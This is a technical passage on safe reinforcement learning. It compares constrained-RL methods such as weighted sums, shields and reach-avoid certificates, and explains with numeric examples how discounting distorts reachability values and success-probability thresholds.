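Sauté often kept its costs low by never completing the task. The weighted sum used the same weight in every task, so its high costs are weak evidence of what a well-chosen weight could achieve. The success rates are far above 0.5, but none reaches 0.95. Raising p isn't a simple fix, because on Hopper, values of p from 0.8 to 1 increased the cost sharply and the success rate only slightly. In practice, p works more like a tuning parameter than a guaranteed minimum success rate.

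### When only the sign matters

Discounting does no harm if the question is only whether the goal can be reached. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) considers deterministic continuous-time systems. A function g is negative inside the target and non-negative outside. The value of a state is the smallest g(x(t)) · e^(−λt) achievable from that state over all controls and times t, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the discounting.

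The factor e^(−λt) is positive, so it can shrink g but not change its sign. For every λ, the value is therefore negative exactly when some way of steering reaches the target. The paper proves that this value is the only solution of a Bellman equation and that repeated updates converge to it. The sign of a learned approximation is less reliable. If g is −1 in the target and the discount is 0.99 per step, a target 2,000 steps away gives a value of about −0.000000002, which a tiny error can turn positive.

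In a random process, the natural counterpart is the average of this smallest discounted number over all runs. With unlimited time, a run that never reaches the target contributes 0, because discounting shrinks its positive values towards 0. The average is therefore negative for any policy with some chance of success, whether that chance is 0.001 or 0.999. Telling such policies apart requires the size of the average, which discounting distorts.

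Shifting the values so that an average of zero corresponds to the threshold doesn't help. Suppose a success counts as −0.05 and a fall into the trap as +0.95. Without discounting, the average over SHORT and LONG runs is negative exactly when the success probability exceeds 0.95. A policy that starts by choosing SHORT with probability 0.4 and otherwise always uses LONG succeeds with probability 0.96, but its discounted average at γ = 0.9 is +0.004, because its falls come at the first step and many of its successes come later.

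### The methods compared

| Method | known beforehand | threshold holds during training | guarantee with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted sum | nothing | no | none to begin with |
| shield with a budget | probabilities relevant to safety | yes | yes, because the shield restricts whatever the network chooses |
| robust shield | simulator samples, and the graph or p_min | yes, with the chosen confidence | yes, for the same reason |
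| adaptive shield without a budget | graph | no | none to begin with |
| adaptive switching | possible and likely next states, and a task policy that meets the threshold | yes, with high confidence | yes, if only the reward learner is a network |
| reach-avoid probability certificates | goal and unsafe states | no | no, because the bound requires the exact V |
| sign-preserving value | target, in a system without randomness | gives no probability | no, because small errors can change the sign |
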